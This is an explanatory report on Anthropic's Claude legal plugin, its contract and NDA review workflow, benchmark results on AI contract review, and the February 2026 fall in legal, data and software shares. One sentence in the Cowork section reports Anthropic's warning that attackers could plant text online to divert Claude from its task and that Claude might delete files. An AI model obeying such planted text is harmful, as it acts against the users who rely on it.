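# Anthropic's legal plugin and the February 2026 fall in data, legal and software shares

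## What happened in February 2026, and who was involved?

On Friday 30 January 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released a free legal plugin for its AI assistant, Claude. The plugin lets Claude do routine work for a company's own lawyers. On Tuesday 3 February shares in legal publishers, data companies and software makers fell sharply in Europe and North America, and over the following days shares in AI developers and chipmakers fell too. The financial press nicknamed the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers subscribe to and use over the internet, often paying per user.

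The question is whether a general AI model, sold to every industry, can take over work that specialist companies charge for. If it can, those companies may have to cut prices or grow more slowly, even if they keep their existing customers.

### Anthropic and its tool

Former members of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its shares were not yet publicly traded in February 2026, though it has since listed on Nasdaq. On 12 February it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Goodman's Law Society Gazette article *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

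Anthropic sold Claude mainly to businesses. Nolan (2026) wrote in January, in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, that Anthropic was reportedly ahead of OpenAI in adoption by companies. In Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*, Scott White, who runs Anthropic's products for businesses, credited Claude Code, its programming assistant, with $1 billion of revenue.

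Claude is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write on almost any subject. It is a general AI model, so a bank, a hospital and a law firm can all use the same one. Most people first used such models as chatbots, which answer one question at a time. An agent plans and carries out the steps of a task that the user sets. For example, a chatbot can explain a contract clause that the user pastes in, while an agent can open a folder of forty contracts, find that clause in each and write up the differences in a spreadsheet.

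Claude Cowork, the desktop application for which Anthropic wrote the legal plugin, is an agent of this sort for people who do not program. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date its launch to 12 January. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can then read, change and create files in it. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), gives the example of turning a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses. Claude makes a plan, works through it and asks before any significant step. The post also warns that Claude might misread an instruction and delete files, and that attackers could plant text on the internet to divert it from its task. Nolan, citing Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, reported that Anthropic had built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

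At first, Anthropic offered Cowork only to subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month, as a "research preview", an early version for testing. It opened the preview to cheaper individual plans on 16 January and to business plans on 23 January. Cowork still ran only on Apple computers on the day the shares fell, and the Windows version came out on 10 February.

A plugin adapts Cowork to a particular kind of job. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) describes what a plugin can contain. Connectors let Claude read from or act in another program, such as a customer database, through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Sub-agents are versions of Claude with their own instructions and data access. Typed shortcuts start a procedure the user has written in advance. A company can alter a plugin in ordinary language rather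 than code.

Anthropic released eleven plugins together and let anyone copy and adapt them. Besides the legal one, they covered sales, finance, marketing, customer support, product management, data analysis, biology research, searching a company's documents, managing to-do lists and creating new plugins. According to Anthropic's documentation, the legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance.

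Anthropic released the plugins on 30 January, according to Goodman and a SiliconANGLE report from that day. Some accounts wrongly date the release to Monday 2 February. The earlier date means that a whole day of trading passed between the release and the fall. The launch of Cowork three weeks earlier had not unsettled the stock market, so Goodman found the reaction to the plugins surprising.

The selling on 3 February began in Europe. Traders and analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI concerns pummel European software stocks* (2026) named the legal plugin as one of the catalysts for a decline already under way. By midday in London, shares in RELX and Wolters Kluwer, two publishers with legal businesses, had each fallen by more than a tenth. Shares in Thomson Reuters fell when the North American exchanges opened. On 5 February, while prices were still unsettled, Anthropic released a stronger model,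 Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the companies sell

Most of the European companies in that first wave are information companies, as is Thomson Reuters. They sell access to specialist content or data, usually by subscription and increasingly bundled with software. Law is not the main business of any of them, except arguably Thomson Reuters.

Thomson Reuters, based in Toronto, owns Westlaw, a database lawyers use to look up court decisions and legislation. Westlaw's editors, also lawyers, summarize the cases and sort them by point of law. The company also offers Practical Law, which provides working guidance from experienced practitioners, and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for research, document review and drafting. It sells tax and accounting software and owns the Reuters news agency. According to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 81% of revenue was recurring in 2025, mostly from subscriptions,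 and the company retained 92% of its business.

RELX, formerly Reed Elsevier, is a British company whose legal division, LexisNexis, is Westlaw's main competitor. Its largest division sells data and analysis that insurers, banks and other customers use to judge risks and detect fraud. The second largest is its scientific and medical division, built around the journal publisher Elsevier. RELX also runs trade exhibitions.

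Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company, sells reference works and software to professionals. It reported revenue of €6.1 billion for 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Its two largest fields are health care, and tax and accounting. Each brought in close to €1.6 billion in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' financial data page *Wolters Kluwer N.V. (AMS:WKL)* (2025).

The table compares the legal division of each of these three companies with the company as a whole. The revenue figures for Thomson Reuters come from its results for the year (Thomson Reuters, 2026), those for RELX from its *Key financial data*, and those for Wolters Kluwer from Stock Analysis. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated the profit shares for Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer in its note *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. RELX's profit share is calculated from its own accounts.

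| Company | Year of revenue figures | Legal division's revenue | Share of group revenue | Share of operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 2025 | $2,868 million | 38% | 45% |
| RELX | 2025 | £1,806 million | 19% | 12% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 2024 | €946 million | about 16% | 10–13% |

In the last quarter reported before the fall, Thomson Reuters' legal division earned $728 million of the company's $1.782 billion revenue, or 41% (Thomson Reuters, 2025). On the day of the fall, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) reported that the division had produced roughly half of the company's $1.46 billion revenue that quarter, but $1.46 billion was the revenue of only the three largest divisions.

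Even the correct percentage, 38%, is a rough guide to what the plugin could threaten. Thomson Reuters divides its business by type of customer, and its legal division serves law firms, courts and governments. Anthropic wrote the plugin for in-house legal teams at companies, which Thomson Reuters serves through a separate division called Corporates. That division had revenue of $1,987 million in 2025, a good deal of it from tax software, but it also sells Westlaw and Practical Law. The 38% therefore leaves out some legal products, including those sold to the customers Anthropic was after, and counts a great deal of court and law-firm research that the plugin does not attempt.

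LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, is less involved in legal work, and it depends less on share trading than its name suggests. Its equities business earned £412 million in 2025 (The TRADE, *LSEG posts revenue increases across markets segment in 2025*), less than 5% of its total income of £8.99 billion (AJ Bell, *LSEG announces £3 billion share buyback as annual profit surges*). The largest share, 44%, came from data and analytics (interactive investor, *London Stock Exchange bounces on share buyback boost*). This business sells prices, company figures and the software that bankers and fund managers use to study them. Another 39% came from running markets, including those for currencies and derivatives, and the rest from share indices and identity checks. LSEG is also Thomson Reuters' largest customer, because it has the exclusive right to supply Reuters news to financial firms.

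Three other British companies fell with them, though none is a legal publisher and the legal plugin did not compete with any of the three. Experian keeps records of how people and businesses repay their debts, and charges lenders to check applicants. Pearson sells courses and tests. Sage makes accounting and payroll software, which smaller businesses mostly rent by subscription, making it the clearest example of SaaS among the seven. *From AI winners to casualties* (2026), an article by the British investment platform AJ Bell, attributes their fall to investors first selling the legal publishers, then noticing that the same release included tools for sales, marketing and other departments.

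### Why these companies had counted as winners

A year earlier, many investors had expected AI to make these companies richer. AJ Bell traces that belief from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to the middle of 2025, a period when the shares of such companies rose strongly. Investors reasoned that language models need reliable material, and these companies held large, orderly collections of data that a newcomer would struggle to assemble. They also already had the customers. A publisher could add an AI assistant to a database that lawyers used every day, save them time and charge more for the subscription.

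Managers made the same case and invested in AI. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, a legal AI company, in 2023 and put more than $200 million into AI in 2024. When RELX announced its 2024 results, the press gave AI much of the credit. One February 2025 headline, later collected in RELX (2025), reads "UK's RELX says generative AI is driving profit growth". During 2025 RELX became one of the ten most valuable companies on the London market.

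RELX's accounts only partly support this story. Its underlying revenue growth, which excludes the effects of currency, acquisitions and disposals, slowed slightly after ChatGPT's release, from 9% in 2022 to 8% in 2023 and 7% in 2024. But adjusted operating profit rose from 31.4% of revenue to 33.9% over the same years. Investors who paid a high price for the shares in early 2025 were therefore paying largely for growth they expected AI to bring later.

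Morningstar dates the worry about AI to the summer of 2025 and connects it with start-ups such as Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The shares had already fallen a long way by the time the plugin came out. Indyk and Masoni reported in *Relx, Wolters Kluwer tumble on Claude legal plug-in* that on the morning of 3 February, with both stocks down about 7% on the day, RELX was 43% below its February 2025 peak and Wolters Kluwer was 58% below its own peak. Before that morning's losses, RELX was already down by nearly two fifths and Wolters Kluwer by more than half.

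On the day of the fall, Morningstar still assumed that AI would help all three publishers' legal businesses grow, and it left its valuations of the companies unchanged. Lars Skovgaard, an investment strategist at Danske Bank, told Reuters that software companies "were assumed to be winners from AI", but that investors had now begun to ask whether the companies would ever earn back what they had spent on AI.

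## What does the Claude legal plugin do for an in-house legal team?

The legal plugin is a folder of text files with plain-English instructions for Claude on how to do routine legal work for a company. With it, Claude can check a supplier's contract, sort incoming non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), look up what the company has already signed with a supplier, and draft replies to common requests.

Most of this work relies on a playbook, a company's written list of the contract terms it prefers, those it will accept and those a senior lawyer must see. A lawyer reviewing a contract by hand checks it for departures from that list, and the plugin has Claude do the first check.

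### What the files contain

Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the guide that comes with the files, describes five commands, which the user types to start a task.

| Command | What Claude produces |
|---|---|
| /review-contract | A comparison of a contract with the playbook, with proposed changes |
| /triage-nda | A green, yellow or red rating for an NDA |
| /vendor-check | A list of existing agreements with a supplier, with their main terms and expiry dates |
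| /brief | A morning summary, a research note on a legal question, or a quick summary of an incident |
| /respond | A reply built from the company's templates, for example to someone asking what personal data it holds on them |

The commands are supported by six skills, which are longer sets of instructions that Claude reads when a task needs them. They cover contract review, NDAs, privacy rules, template replies, legal risk ratings and meeting preparation. The contract review skill is about 10 kilobytes of text, or a few printed pages.

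Anthropic did not train a special legal model for the plugin, so Claude relies on what it learned about law in its general training. Lawyers at the Australian firm Allens tried the plugin in February and reached the same view. *AI and the legal profession*, by Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage, describes it as a general-purpose model with legal workflows on top.

The folder also contains no statutes or court decisions. Its ready-made connectors give Claude access to the company's own material: messages in Slack, files in Box and Egnyte, projects in Atlassian's software, and email, calendars and documents in Microsoft 365. Claude can find last year's supplier contract, but it has no legal database like Westlaw to search. The research note from /brief is therefore riskier than a contract review, because language models sometimes invent citations. If a company has not connected one of the tools,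 Claude notes the gap and suggests a manual check.

According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, its staff had built and used all eleven of the January plugins. At launch, each plugin was saved on the user's own computer. Anthropic had not yet added a way to share plugins across a company, so a legal team that edited a plugin's instructions had to keep its copies consistent by hand.

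### How Claude reviews a contract

Suppose a company wants to rent software and the supplier sends its standard contract. The company's lawyer types /review-contract and attaches the document. Following the instructions in Anthropic's *review-contract*, Claude first asks which side the company is on, when the deal has to close, what the lawyer is most worried about and whether there is any useful background. If the lawyer answers only some of these questions, Claude carries on and notes its assumptions.

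Claude then looks for the playbook, a file named legal.local.md in a folder the user has shared. If there isn't one, Claude offers to help write one. It can also review the contract against general commercial standards, as long as it labels the result as generic.

After loading the playbook, Claude reads the whole contract before judging any clause, because one clause can undo another. For example, a contract may limit each party's liability on one page and exempt most of their obligations from that limit on the next. Claude then reviews at least twelve types of clause, including liability, ownership of intellectual property, data protection, payment and termination, and gives each a color.

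Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill* defines the colors:

- **Green:** the clause matches the company's standard position or improves on it. The lawyer need not negotiate.
- **Yellow:** the clause falls short of the standard position but stays within a range that the company can negotiate. Claude drafts new wording and a fallback.
- **Red:** the clause falls outside the acceptable range, meets one of the company's conditions for escalation or poses a serious risk. A senior lawyer, an outside law firm or a manager with the authority to decide should look at it.

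For each yellow or red clause, Claude quotes the existing text and writes a replacement, a marked-up change that lawyers call a redline. It adds a short reason that the lawyer can show to the other side, and rates the change as essential, important or nice to have. The review ends with a summary of the main issues and advice to raise the essential points first in negotiation and trade away minor ones to win the important ones.

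### Example: a cap on liability

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. In Anthropic's sample playbook, the standard position is a cap of 12 months of fees that applies to both parties. A cap of 6 to 24 months of fees is acceptable, and clauses with unlimited liability go to a senior lawyer.

Suppose the software costs $100,000 a year and the supplier offers a cap of three months' fees, or $25,000. If a fault in the software then cost the company $80,000, it could recover $25,000 and would bear the other $55,000. With the standard cap of $100,000, it could recover the full loss. The table shows how the rules apply to this offer and some alternatives.

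| Cap offered | Amount | Color |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $25,000 | Red |
| 6 months | $50,000 | Yellow |
| 12 months | $100,000 | Green |
| 18 months | $150,000 | Green |
| No cap | Unlimited | Red |

The three-month offer is red because it is below the six-month minimum. Claude has to combine two files, the playbook and the skill, to classify it. The playbook lists unlimited liability as a reason to escalate a liability clause, but not a cap that is too low. The skill has the general rule that anything outside the acceptable range is red.

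Claude would then propose changing "three months" to "twelve months" in the clause, with a fallback of six months, the least the company could accept without going to a senior lawyer. Anthropic counts badly inadequate liability protection among the essential points, which the company should never concede without escalating them.

The rules can conflict. A cap of 36 months, or $300,000, would be green because it is better for this customer than the standard position, but also red because it is outside the acceptable range. The sample playbook has only one set of numbers, though software sellers usually want a low cap and buyers a high one. Claude must use the lawyer's answers about the deal to choose the rating, or the company must write a more precise playbook.

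### Example: three non-disclosure agreements

In an NDA, parties promise to keep shared information confidential. Companies sign NDAs before many business discussions, often on nearly identical terms, so a lawyer who reads every one spends a lot of time on documents that need no changes. Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* has Claude check each NDA under ten headings and decide who needs to see it.

Imagine that the sales team sends over three NDAs. The first binds both parties, runs for two years and keeps information confidential for three years after that. It has the five usual exceptions, for information that:

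- is public;
- the recipient already knew;
- the recipient developed independently;
- the recipient lawfully received from someone else;
- the law requires the recipient to disclose.

The other terms are also ordinary. They let the company share information with its employees and advisers, keep copies the law requires, and settle disputes in a familiar jurisdiction. This NDA is green, so someone with the authority to sign can approve it the same day without a lawyer's review.

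The second NDA is the same except that it lacks the exception for information the recipient already knew. A lawyer can easily add the missing sentence, so the NDA is yellow, and Anthropic suggests allowing one or two working days. The color depends on which exception is missing. The NDA would be red if it lacked the exception for independent development, because the other party could later claim that the company had used its secrets to build a product. It would also be red without the exception for disclosures required by law, because the company could then have to choose between breaking the contract and disobeying a court.

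The third NDA has all the standard terms, but a sentence near the end bars the company from selling a competing product for two years. This non-compete clause makes the NDA red regardless of its other terms. Anthropic's instruction is not to sign it. A lawyer should review the whole document, which typically takes three to five working days, and then negotiate, offer the company's own standard NDA, or refuse.

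If Claude wrongly marks the first NDA red, a lawyer loses a little time, but if it wrongly marks the third one green, the company could agree to stay out of a market before any lawyer has read the clause. Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent about lawyer review. Under them, qualified lawyers should review all of Claude's analysis, yet green NDAs go for signature without a lawyer's review. A cautious legal team could check a sample of the green NDAs, or start by checking all of them.

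### What the company has to supply

Anthropic says that the plugin does not give legal advice, and that licensed lawyers should review its analysis before anyone relies on it. The sample playbook reflects American practice, mainly the law of Delaware, New York and California. A company in Britain or the Netherlands has to rewrite the playbook before using the plugin.

Even an American company needs to replace the sample positions with its own. This is easy if it already has a good playbook, but many of its legal team's rules may be unwritten. Anthropic's *Organize your legal workflows using projects* recommends starting with the best-documented process, because Claude produces better standards from a thorough playbook. If a playbook asks only for a "reasonable" liability cap, Claude has to choose the number.

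Kozaris and colleagues at Allens found the plugin well made for such an early product, but thought that a legal team without technical support might struggle to get much out of it. They preferred specialist legal products for ease of use and control of data, and pointed out that lawyers are more likely to adopt a tool that works inside Word and Outlook, where they already work.

Confidentiality is also a concern, because contracts contain trade secrets and a legal team's files contain its advice. In many legal systems, privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court, and sharing them with outsiders can put that protection at risk. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), a guide for legal departments, states that for customers on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic does not train models on their data and connectors show Claude only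 what the user already has permission to see.

The guide contradicts itself on how long Anthropic keeps the data. It first says Enterprise customers can choose to have nothing kept from Cowork sessions. In the next answer, it says Cowork cannot work without storing data on Anthropic's servers for at least 30 days. The second answer is more specific and includes a technical reason, so a company should probably plan on 30 days. These settings reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't determine whether a court would treat an exchange with Claude as privileged. Anthropic notes that law firms usually add their own policies on which matters and documents Claude may handle.

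### How accurately does AI review contracts?

Researchers and software companies tested AI on contract work several times in 2025 and 2026. AI companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. Several of the testers sell competing products.

The test closest to the plugin's ordinary use came from Fujitsu's research laboratory in India. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) took 40 rules at random from a real company's NDA playbook and put them in a legal.local.md file. They then wrote their own prompt for Claude Cowork to check four real NDAs against every rule, instead of using the plugin's commands. Company staff had already determined or checked the correct answers.

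Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released during the February sell-off, got 85.0% of the 160 decisions right. It made 24 mistakes, an average of six per NDA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, got 75.6% right.

These percentages overstate how well the systems find problems, because most clauses complied with the playbook. On the researchers' full set of 95 rules and five NDAs, a program that approved everything would have been right 86.5% of the time without finding any problems. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of real problems that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Opus scored 65.4 out of 100 and Sonnet 52.6.

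Malik and colleagues also tested their own system, which breaks each rule into true-or-false questions, has a language model answer them from the contract, and leaves the final decision to a conventional logic program. Using an older Claude model, it scored 70.8, about five points more than Opus. The test covered only four contracts, so that lead is weak evidence that the system is better.

Their evidence on consistency is stronger. They put each question to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, ten times. With a simple prompt, it answered 76.1% of the questions correctly on a single run, but only 69.1% correctly on all ten. Their own system's score fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%. They did not repeat this test with Cowork, but a legal team could easily try it by running the same NDA several times.

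Claude has to find a clause before it can judge it. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could find 41 types of clause in 102 commercial contracts, using 4,128 questions. Each model had to quote the whole passage that trained law students had marked, or answer that the contract had no such clause. GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1 score, 0.644 out of 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.523.

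Judging by its published scores, Claude quoted the full relevant passage about 62% of the time when there was one. When there was none, it still quoted something about a third of the time. But it wrongly reported that a clause was missing in only 2.5% of cases. Most of its errors were therefore incomplete or irrelevant quotations, which a lawyer might notice on reading them.

Other mistakes involve details within a clause. In *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), LegalOn compared the contract review software it sells with general AI models. It tested 11 systems on 21 rules, and another AI model judged 3,282 paired reviews. The general models often found the right clause but failed to check whether a number was within the limit, or accepted a clause that met only one of two conditions. They were also poor at noticing when a required statement was missing. Failing to check a number could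 let through the three-month liability cap, and failing to notice a missing statement could let through the NDA without an exception.

LegalOn chose rules that require precision, and it gave the general models the whole contract and all the rules at once. The legal plugin instructs Claude to go through a contract clause by clause, which may prevent some of these errors, but LegalOn did not test that.

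Proposing new wording seems to be harder for AI than finding information. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared four legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks. According to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers scored 79.7% on redlining and beat all the products. The products did better at extracting data and answering questions about documents, and they worked 6 to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

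Claude also scored below a lawyer on redlining in an April 2026 test. Ivo, another seller of contract review software, ran the test itself, although Leong's report on it is titled *Independent benchmark study*. Ivo gave 19 real contracts to its own product, to an experienced lawyer at a large American firm and to Claude for Word, running Opus 4.6. Three lawyers marked the results without knowing who had produced them. Leong reports average scores of 4.56 for the lawyer, 4.52 for Ivo and 3.50 for Claude. Claude trailed Ivo most on judgment and on making small, precise edits. The lawyer took about half an hour per contract, while Ivo took under three minutes on average.

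General models did better in a test of drafting from scratch. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. General tools were slightly more reliable than specialist legal ones. On high-risk tasks, specialist tools warned of a legal problem in 83% of their drafts and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave no warnings. The lawyers were better than the tools at understanding what a client wanted and at combining several documents.

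Cheaper models carry more risk. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) examined clauses written by lightweight models and rated 36.3% of them at the middle of a five-level risk scale and 22.9% one level higher. Many of the clauses looked professional but were ambiguous or incomplete, so good style is a poor guide to whether a clause is safe to use.

Long assignments are harder still. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey published results on more than 1,200 tasks modeled on law firm work. The leading models fully completed fewer than 10% of them, according to Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*. But the marking was very strict. The tasks had 75,000 criteria in all, an average of about 60 per task, and a model failed a task if it missed any one of them. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, would complete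 only about 9% of tasks with 60 criteria.

For an in-house team, the results support using Claude for a first pass, with a lawyer checking what matters. In the Fujitsu test, six of Claude's 40 answers on an average NDA were wrong, and a lawyer would not have known which six. The time the plugin saves therefore depends on how quickly the lawyer can check its answers. When LegalBenchmarks.ai asked 72 lawyers what would most increase their use of AI, 35% chose easier checking and 21% chose better accuracy.

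### What Claude for Legal added in May 2026

On 12 May 2026 Anthropic released a much larger set of legal tools, called Claude for Legal. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), the Italian edition of the announcement, lists twelve new plugins and more than twenty connectors.

Commercial Legal, the plugin closest to the original, reviews supplier contracts and NDAs. It begins with an interview about the company's playbook, its attitude to risk and who approves what, so the team doesn't start from a blank file. It also keeps separate positions for buying and selling, which the sample playbook in the first plugin did not. Lawve AI's *Commercial Legal* describes commands that list contracts due for renewal in the next 90 days, trace a contract's changes through all its amendments, and send a problem to the right person for approval. The plugin can also suggest updates to the playbook.

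Eight other plugins each cover an area of legal work: mergers and board business, employment, privacy, product launches, regulation, the use of AI, intellectual property, and litigation. The employment plugin tracks deadlines for employees' leave, and the litigation plugin can assemble a chronology of a case. Of the last three plugins, one is for law students, one is for legal clinics, and one is for finding and installing skills that other people have written.

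Claude could now also work directly in Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint, which partly addressed the Allens lawyers' criticism. A lawyer can have Claude redline a contract in Word and then write the covering email in Outlook, without having to explain the deal to it again.

Two of the new connectors give Claude access to the Free Law Project's collection of millions of American court opinions and to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which draws on Westlaw. Others connect Claude to the systems companies use to store, negotiate and sign contracts.

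Companies can also have Anthropic host a legal agent for them. Anthropic's example is an agent that sorts thousands of incoming NDAs. At that volume, even if the agent wrongly marked only a small share green, a number of bad agreements could reach someone ready to sign them.

Anthropic reports large time savings in its own legal department, where lawyers review Claude's work. Assessing a project's privacy risks used to take about two hours and now takes thirty minutes. Reviewing marketing material takes one day instead of two or three. Anthropic gives no error rates with these figures.

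In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026), Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades called the May release "a clear win" for in-house teams short of money. Zach Posner, a co-founder of The LegalTech Fund, thought Anthropic might get 80% of the way to being a proper legal technology provider, but doubted that a company serving many professions would give the remaining 20% the time and attention it needs.

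## Which shares fell, and by how much?

LegalZoom, an American company that sells legal services online, lost almost a fifth of its market value on Tuesday 3 February. Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer each lost between 13% and 16%. The table shows how far ten companies' shares fell between Monday's close and Tuesday's.

The figures for Wolters Kluwer and the five London companies come from Alliance News' *Late market roundup*, and four of them were calculated from its closing prices. The figures for Thomson Reuters, LegalZoom and FactSet come from CNN (2026), and the figure for DocuSign comes from Above the Law's *Anthropic Enters Legal Tech, Legal Tech Enters Freefall* (2026).

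| Company | Main products | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information and software | 15.8% |
| RELX | Risk data, scientific journals, legal information | 14.4% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Health, tax and legal information and software | 13% |
| LSEG | Financial data, markets | 12.8% |
| DocuSign | Electronic signatures | 11% |
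| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Pearson | Courses and tests | 7.7% |
| Experian | Credit records | 6.8% |
| Sage | Accounting and payroll software | 6.5% |

DocuSign's figure is the least certain, because Above the Law does not say whether it is a closing figure. But it fits Goodman's range of 7–11% for DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe. Salesforce fell 6.9% and Adobe 7.3%, so the top of the range is presumably DocuSign's.

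### Why published figures differ

Reporters wrote many of the most widely quoted articles while the exchanges were still open. The next table shows how four companies' shares moved during the day, in London time. It uses Sharecast's 12:30 report (2026), Stonor's *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears* (2026) from 13:43, and the closing figures.

| Company | 12:30 | 13:43 | Close |
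|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | 11% | 13% | 14.4% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 8.8% | 9.9% | 13% |
| LSEG | 7.3% | about 8% | 12.8% |
| Pearson | 4% | 3.8% | 7.7% |

Most of RELX's fall had happened by lunchtime. During the afternoon, Pearson's loss roughly doubled and LSEG's grew by about five percentage points. The New York exchanges opened at 14:30 London time, and American financial data companies fell there too. Articles that put Pearson's fall at 4% or LSEG's at 8% were therefore correct when they appeared, but did not cover the last hours of trading.

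The 17% fall sometimes quoted for RELX matches the lowest price of the day. RELX was buying back its own shares, and the lowest price it paid was 2,145p (RELX, 2026), which is 17% below Monday's close of 2,585p. The shares recovered a little and closed at 2,214p, down 14.4%. RELX bought 373,957 shares that day at an average of about 2,336p, and paid more than the closing price for most of them.

Thomson Reuters shares closed down nearly 16% in both Toronto and New York, according to Reuters' *Live Markets*. Some reports give a larger fall because they used prices from earlier in the day. Marchese reported a fall of more than 17% in Toronto during trading. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) gives 18%, using an earlier price for Thomson Reuters alongside closing prices for some American companies.

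The Alliance News report gives two conflicting figures for Experian's fall: 8.3% in the text, and 6.8% in the list of closing prices, where the shares are down 185p at 2,555p. The lower figure is more reliable because the list ranks Experian fifth among the day's biggest fallers, behind Pearson, and a fall of 8.3% would have put it third.

Reports of the following day, Wednesday 4 February, have the same problem. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reported Thomson Reuters down about 2%, RELX down about 4% and LSEG down as much as 6.9%. By the close, Thomson Reuters had gained nearly 2%, while RELX had lost 1.3% and LSEG 0.1%, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

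### How large was the fall?

Thomson Reuters had its largest one-day fall on record, and Reuters reported that RELX was heading for its largest since 1988. Cingari's *Software sector sell-off* links the 1988 comparison to the 17% fall, but Reuters made it when RELX shares were down 14%, so it does not depend on the day's lowest price.

American software shares fell less. A group tracked by the investment bank Goldman Sachs fell 6%, its worst day since the sell-off over tariffs in April 2025. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4%. Such measures differ because they include different companies and weight them differently. The S&P index gives the largest companies the most weight, and Microsoft, the largest, fell only 2.9%.

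The index lost 12.8% over the five trading days to 3 February, its largest five-day fall since March 2020. Roughly two thirds of that loss came before the day investors reacted to the plugin.

The wider stock market fell much less. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies in all industries, lost 0.84%. In London, an index of technology companies fell 11.8%, but the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies fell only 0.26%, after reaching a record high earlier in the day, as Lakshmi reported in *FTSE 100 retreats from record high as tech selloff offsets gains*. Rising gold and copper prices had lifted mining shares.

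The best-known estimate of the total loss comes from Bloomberg News. *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*, by Reinicke, Easton and Ren, reports that software, financial services and asset management companies lost $285 billion in market value on 3 February. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so the estimate includes paper losses on shares that nobody sold.

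The $285 billion estimate does not isolate the plugin's effect. Bloomberg did not list the companies it counted, and some companies in the three industries had other bad news. PayPal, for example, lost about a fifth of its value after disappointing results and a change of chief executive. If Bloomberg included PayPal, part of the estimated loss had nothing to do with Anthropic. But the estimate excludes advertising, where investors were also selling because of AI.

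*The Wall Street Journal* separately estimated the losses at about $300 billion by adding up those on two S&P indexes that cover software developers, financial data providers and stock exchanges. Fahrutdinov quotes this estimate in *Threat from new AI tools wiped out $300 billion of capitalization*.

Estimates that cover more than one day are larger. Reuters calculated that the S&P 500 software and services index lost about $830 billion between 28 January and 4 February. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) reported that the companies in a large software fund lost almost $1 trillion over seven days. These totals overlap with each other and with the one-day estimates, so they cannot be added together.

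The nickname "SaaSpocalypse" came from the share-trading desk at Jefferies, an American investment bank. Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the desk, explained it in Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* as "an apocalypse for software-as-a-service stocks". He was describing a slump in software shares that had begun before the plugin came out. Above the Law and others then also used the word for the fall in legal publishers' shares, although companies such as RELX sell much besides software.

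### How the selling spread

According to Reinicke and colleagues, investors first sold shares in companies that provide legal technology and data, then in most of the software industry and much of financial technology. By the end of Tuesday, investors had also sold shares in advertising groups, consultancies and lenders.

In advertising, Omnicom fell 11.2%, Publicis 8.9% and WPP 8.7%. Reuters reported that investors in a Barclays survey published the day before had ranked the three companies as the top "AI losers" in their industry. Publicis announced its annual results on Tuesday, so AI may not explain its whole fall. Publicis and WPP dropped to new lows on Wednesday.

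Shares in consultancies that build and run computer systems for other companies fell because AI can increasingly write software. Capgemini, a French company, fell 9.2% on Tuesday, and EPAM Systems, an American one, fell 12.9%.

The fall reached Asia on Wednesday. *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (Lee and Salve, 2026) reported that an index of Indian IT companies was down 5.8%. Two of the largest, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, were down 7.3% and 7%. Indian IT shares had risen on Tuesday after the country announced a trade deal with the United States, so Wednesday's fall partly reversed that gain. In Japan, the IT services company TIS lost almost 16%. *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* (Easton, Ren and Reinicke) reported that Xero, an accounting software company listed in Sydney, fell by as much as 16%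 during trading.

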